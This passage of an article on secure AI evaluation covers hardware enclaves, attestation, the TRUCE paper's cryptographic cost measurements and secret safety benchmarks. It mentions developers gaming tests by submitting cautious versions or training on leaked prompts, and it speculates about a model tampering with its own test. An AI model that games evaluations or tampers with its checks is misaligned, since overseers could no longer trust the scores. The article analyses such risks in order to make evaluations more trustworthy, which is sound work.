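Google also chose which model to upload. A developer that expects a safety test could submit an unusually cautious version, just as Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena that differed from the one people could download. The enclave could publish a hash of the weights it tested, but customers would have nothing to compare it with unless the developer's ordinary service also ran in an enclave. That may become more common, as Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing such a service.

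Even if the weights match, the tested system may differ from the one customers use. Developers can add filters to their public services that block dangerous questions or answers. If an enclave contains only the model, readers can learn little about those filters from the score.

### TRUCE and the cost of cryptography

Researchers at Microsoft had built a similar system two years earlier. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes five arrangements for evaluators. In three, the participants trust the developer, the benchmark's owner or a third party to see the secrets. The fourth uses an enclave, and the fifth uses *secure multi-party computation*, a cryptographic method in which two computers compute a result together without showing each other their data.

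In a simple version of this method, each secret number is the sum of two random-looking parts. If the number is 7, the evaluator's computer might hold 52 and the developer's −45. Each computer can add using only its own parts, but the two have to exchange messages to multiply secret numbers. A language model does billions of multiplications for every token, so running one this way requires a lot of communication.

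Rajore and colleagues measured the time per item for three language models and an image model, VGG16:

| Model | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Cryptography | Data exchanged for the whole test with cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.00137 s | 0.00161 s | 1.3 s | 1.4 TB |
| Airavata | 0.00832 s | 0.00845 s | 12.2 s | 76 TB |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05298 s | 0.05354 s | 12.3 s | 199 TB |
| VGG16 | 0.00055 s | 0.00058 s | 0.3 s | 3.2 TB |

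The enclave slowed Llama 2 7B by only 1%, while cryptography made it more than 200 times slower. The full test of 5,153 items takes less than five minutes in the enclave and almost 18 hours with cryptography. The cryptographic method also relied on a very fast connection between the two computers, at 24 gigabits per second. At one gigabit per second, sending its 199 terabytes of data would take 18 days. These timings are for inputs of 100 tokens, so a current model that reasons for thousands of tokens per question would take far longer.

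Unlike an enclave, cryptography doesn't require anyone to trust a chip manufacturer. But the version in TRUCE assumes that both sides run the agreed program honestly, and it reveals the model's architecture, which developers of closed models usually keep secret. An enclave can hide the architecture too.

A *zero-knowledge proof*, another cryptographic tool, lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could publish a hash of its weights, run a benchmark, and prove that a model with those weights achieved the score, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. This prevents false scores but does not keep the benchmark secret, because the developer would have to read the items to run the model on them. Producing the proof also takes much more computing than running the model, because it has to cover every step of the calculation.

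Rajore and colleagues suggest such proofs for a different purpose, which is to stop a dishonest owner from showing an auditor a good set of items and then testing models on a bad one. The owner would publish a hash commitment to the items and prove that the test used those items. An enclave makes this proof unnecessary because it can itself check the items against the commitment.

### What outsiders can check without seeing the items

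Participants in a future test could publish the attestation along with hashes of the items and the weights. The chip measures only the software that starts the enclave, so the test code would have to compute these two hashes and include them in its results. Outsiders could then confirm that a genuine chip ran a particular harness on a particular model and set of items, without reading the items. If two developers' results showed the same hashes for the harness and the items, readers would know that the test and its settings were the same for both models.

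Outsiders can also examine the software long after the test. Miller explains that some providers keep public logs of their attestations and code, so auditors can find out what was running on a given day. A small company called teemoon has used such records to review dozens of versions of NEAR AI's software. In August it noted that some of the controls needed no password. The intruder used those controls three months later, but teemoon had missed the two other flaws that made the attack possible.

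An attestation covers only what happens inside the enclave. AVERI's staff judged Gemini's answers outside it, so even a perfect attestation could not have shown that they judged fairly. It also could not have confirmed that no model had processed the AILuminate items before, and outsiders have to take MLCommons' word for that.

Above all, an attestation does not show whether the test items are good. Epoch AI could have run the first version of FrontierMath in an enclave and received a valid attestation, even though it later had to correct or remove 42% of the problems. Trask and colleagues hope that attestation will one day be as simple to use as the padlock icon in a web browser, which has the same limitation because it shows only that the connection to a shop is secure, not whether the shop is honest.

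Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampers with its own test, because the hashes would no longer match. This seems optimistic. The chip, by their account, measures the software as it loads, so the hashes might not reveal a later change. The intruder at NEAR AI, for example, ran malicious code on a server that was already running.

### Questions that can never be published

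Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that this kind of protection matters most for very sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or tests run by government bodies. Some of the questions in these tests are too dangerous to publish even after the test. A government's questions about biological weapons could also reveal what the government knows, and the model's answers may be more dangerous than the questions.

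Such items are also hard to replace, because few people have both the expertise and the permission to write them. Their owner will want to use them for years, and every run through an ordinary endpoint raises the risk of a leak. The items may be especially likely to be kept in a company's records, since they look like the misuse its security staff are trying to catch. MiniMax's monitoring shows how a security system can store material that the company has promised not to keep.

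A leak of the test prompts could make a dangerous model look safer than it is. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of dangerous prompts, and its developer then trains it to refuse 500 of the 1,000 prompts in a test. If the model learns to refuse only those 500, its measured rate of harmful answers falls to 5%, but it still gives harmful answers to 10% of new dangerous prompts.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the developer to fix the problems found in testing. If AVERI found prompts that drew dangerous instructions from Gemini, Google would need more than the failure rate to fix the problem. AVERI could give Google some of these prompts and retire them from the benchmark, but it would then be using up its best items first.

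The public will never see these items, so someone else has to check them. Rajore and colleagues propose running the check inside the enclave and releasing only the result. Several strong models could answer each question that has a fixed answer, and the enclave could report how often they disagree with the answer key. This works less well for AILuminate, where someone has to judge how much an answer would help a criminal. A prompt asking for something any encyclopedia explains is a poor test of danger, and recognising the harder cases takes a specialist.

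A trusted specialist could read a random sample, as an auditor might do for FrontierMath. AVERI has seen the prompts it used, but it is not a fully independent judge of them because its representatives sat on the working groups that wrote AILuminate's definitions of harm. A government institute with cleared staff might be better placed, provided it had not written the items.
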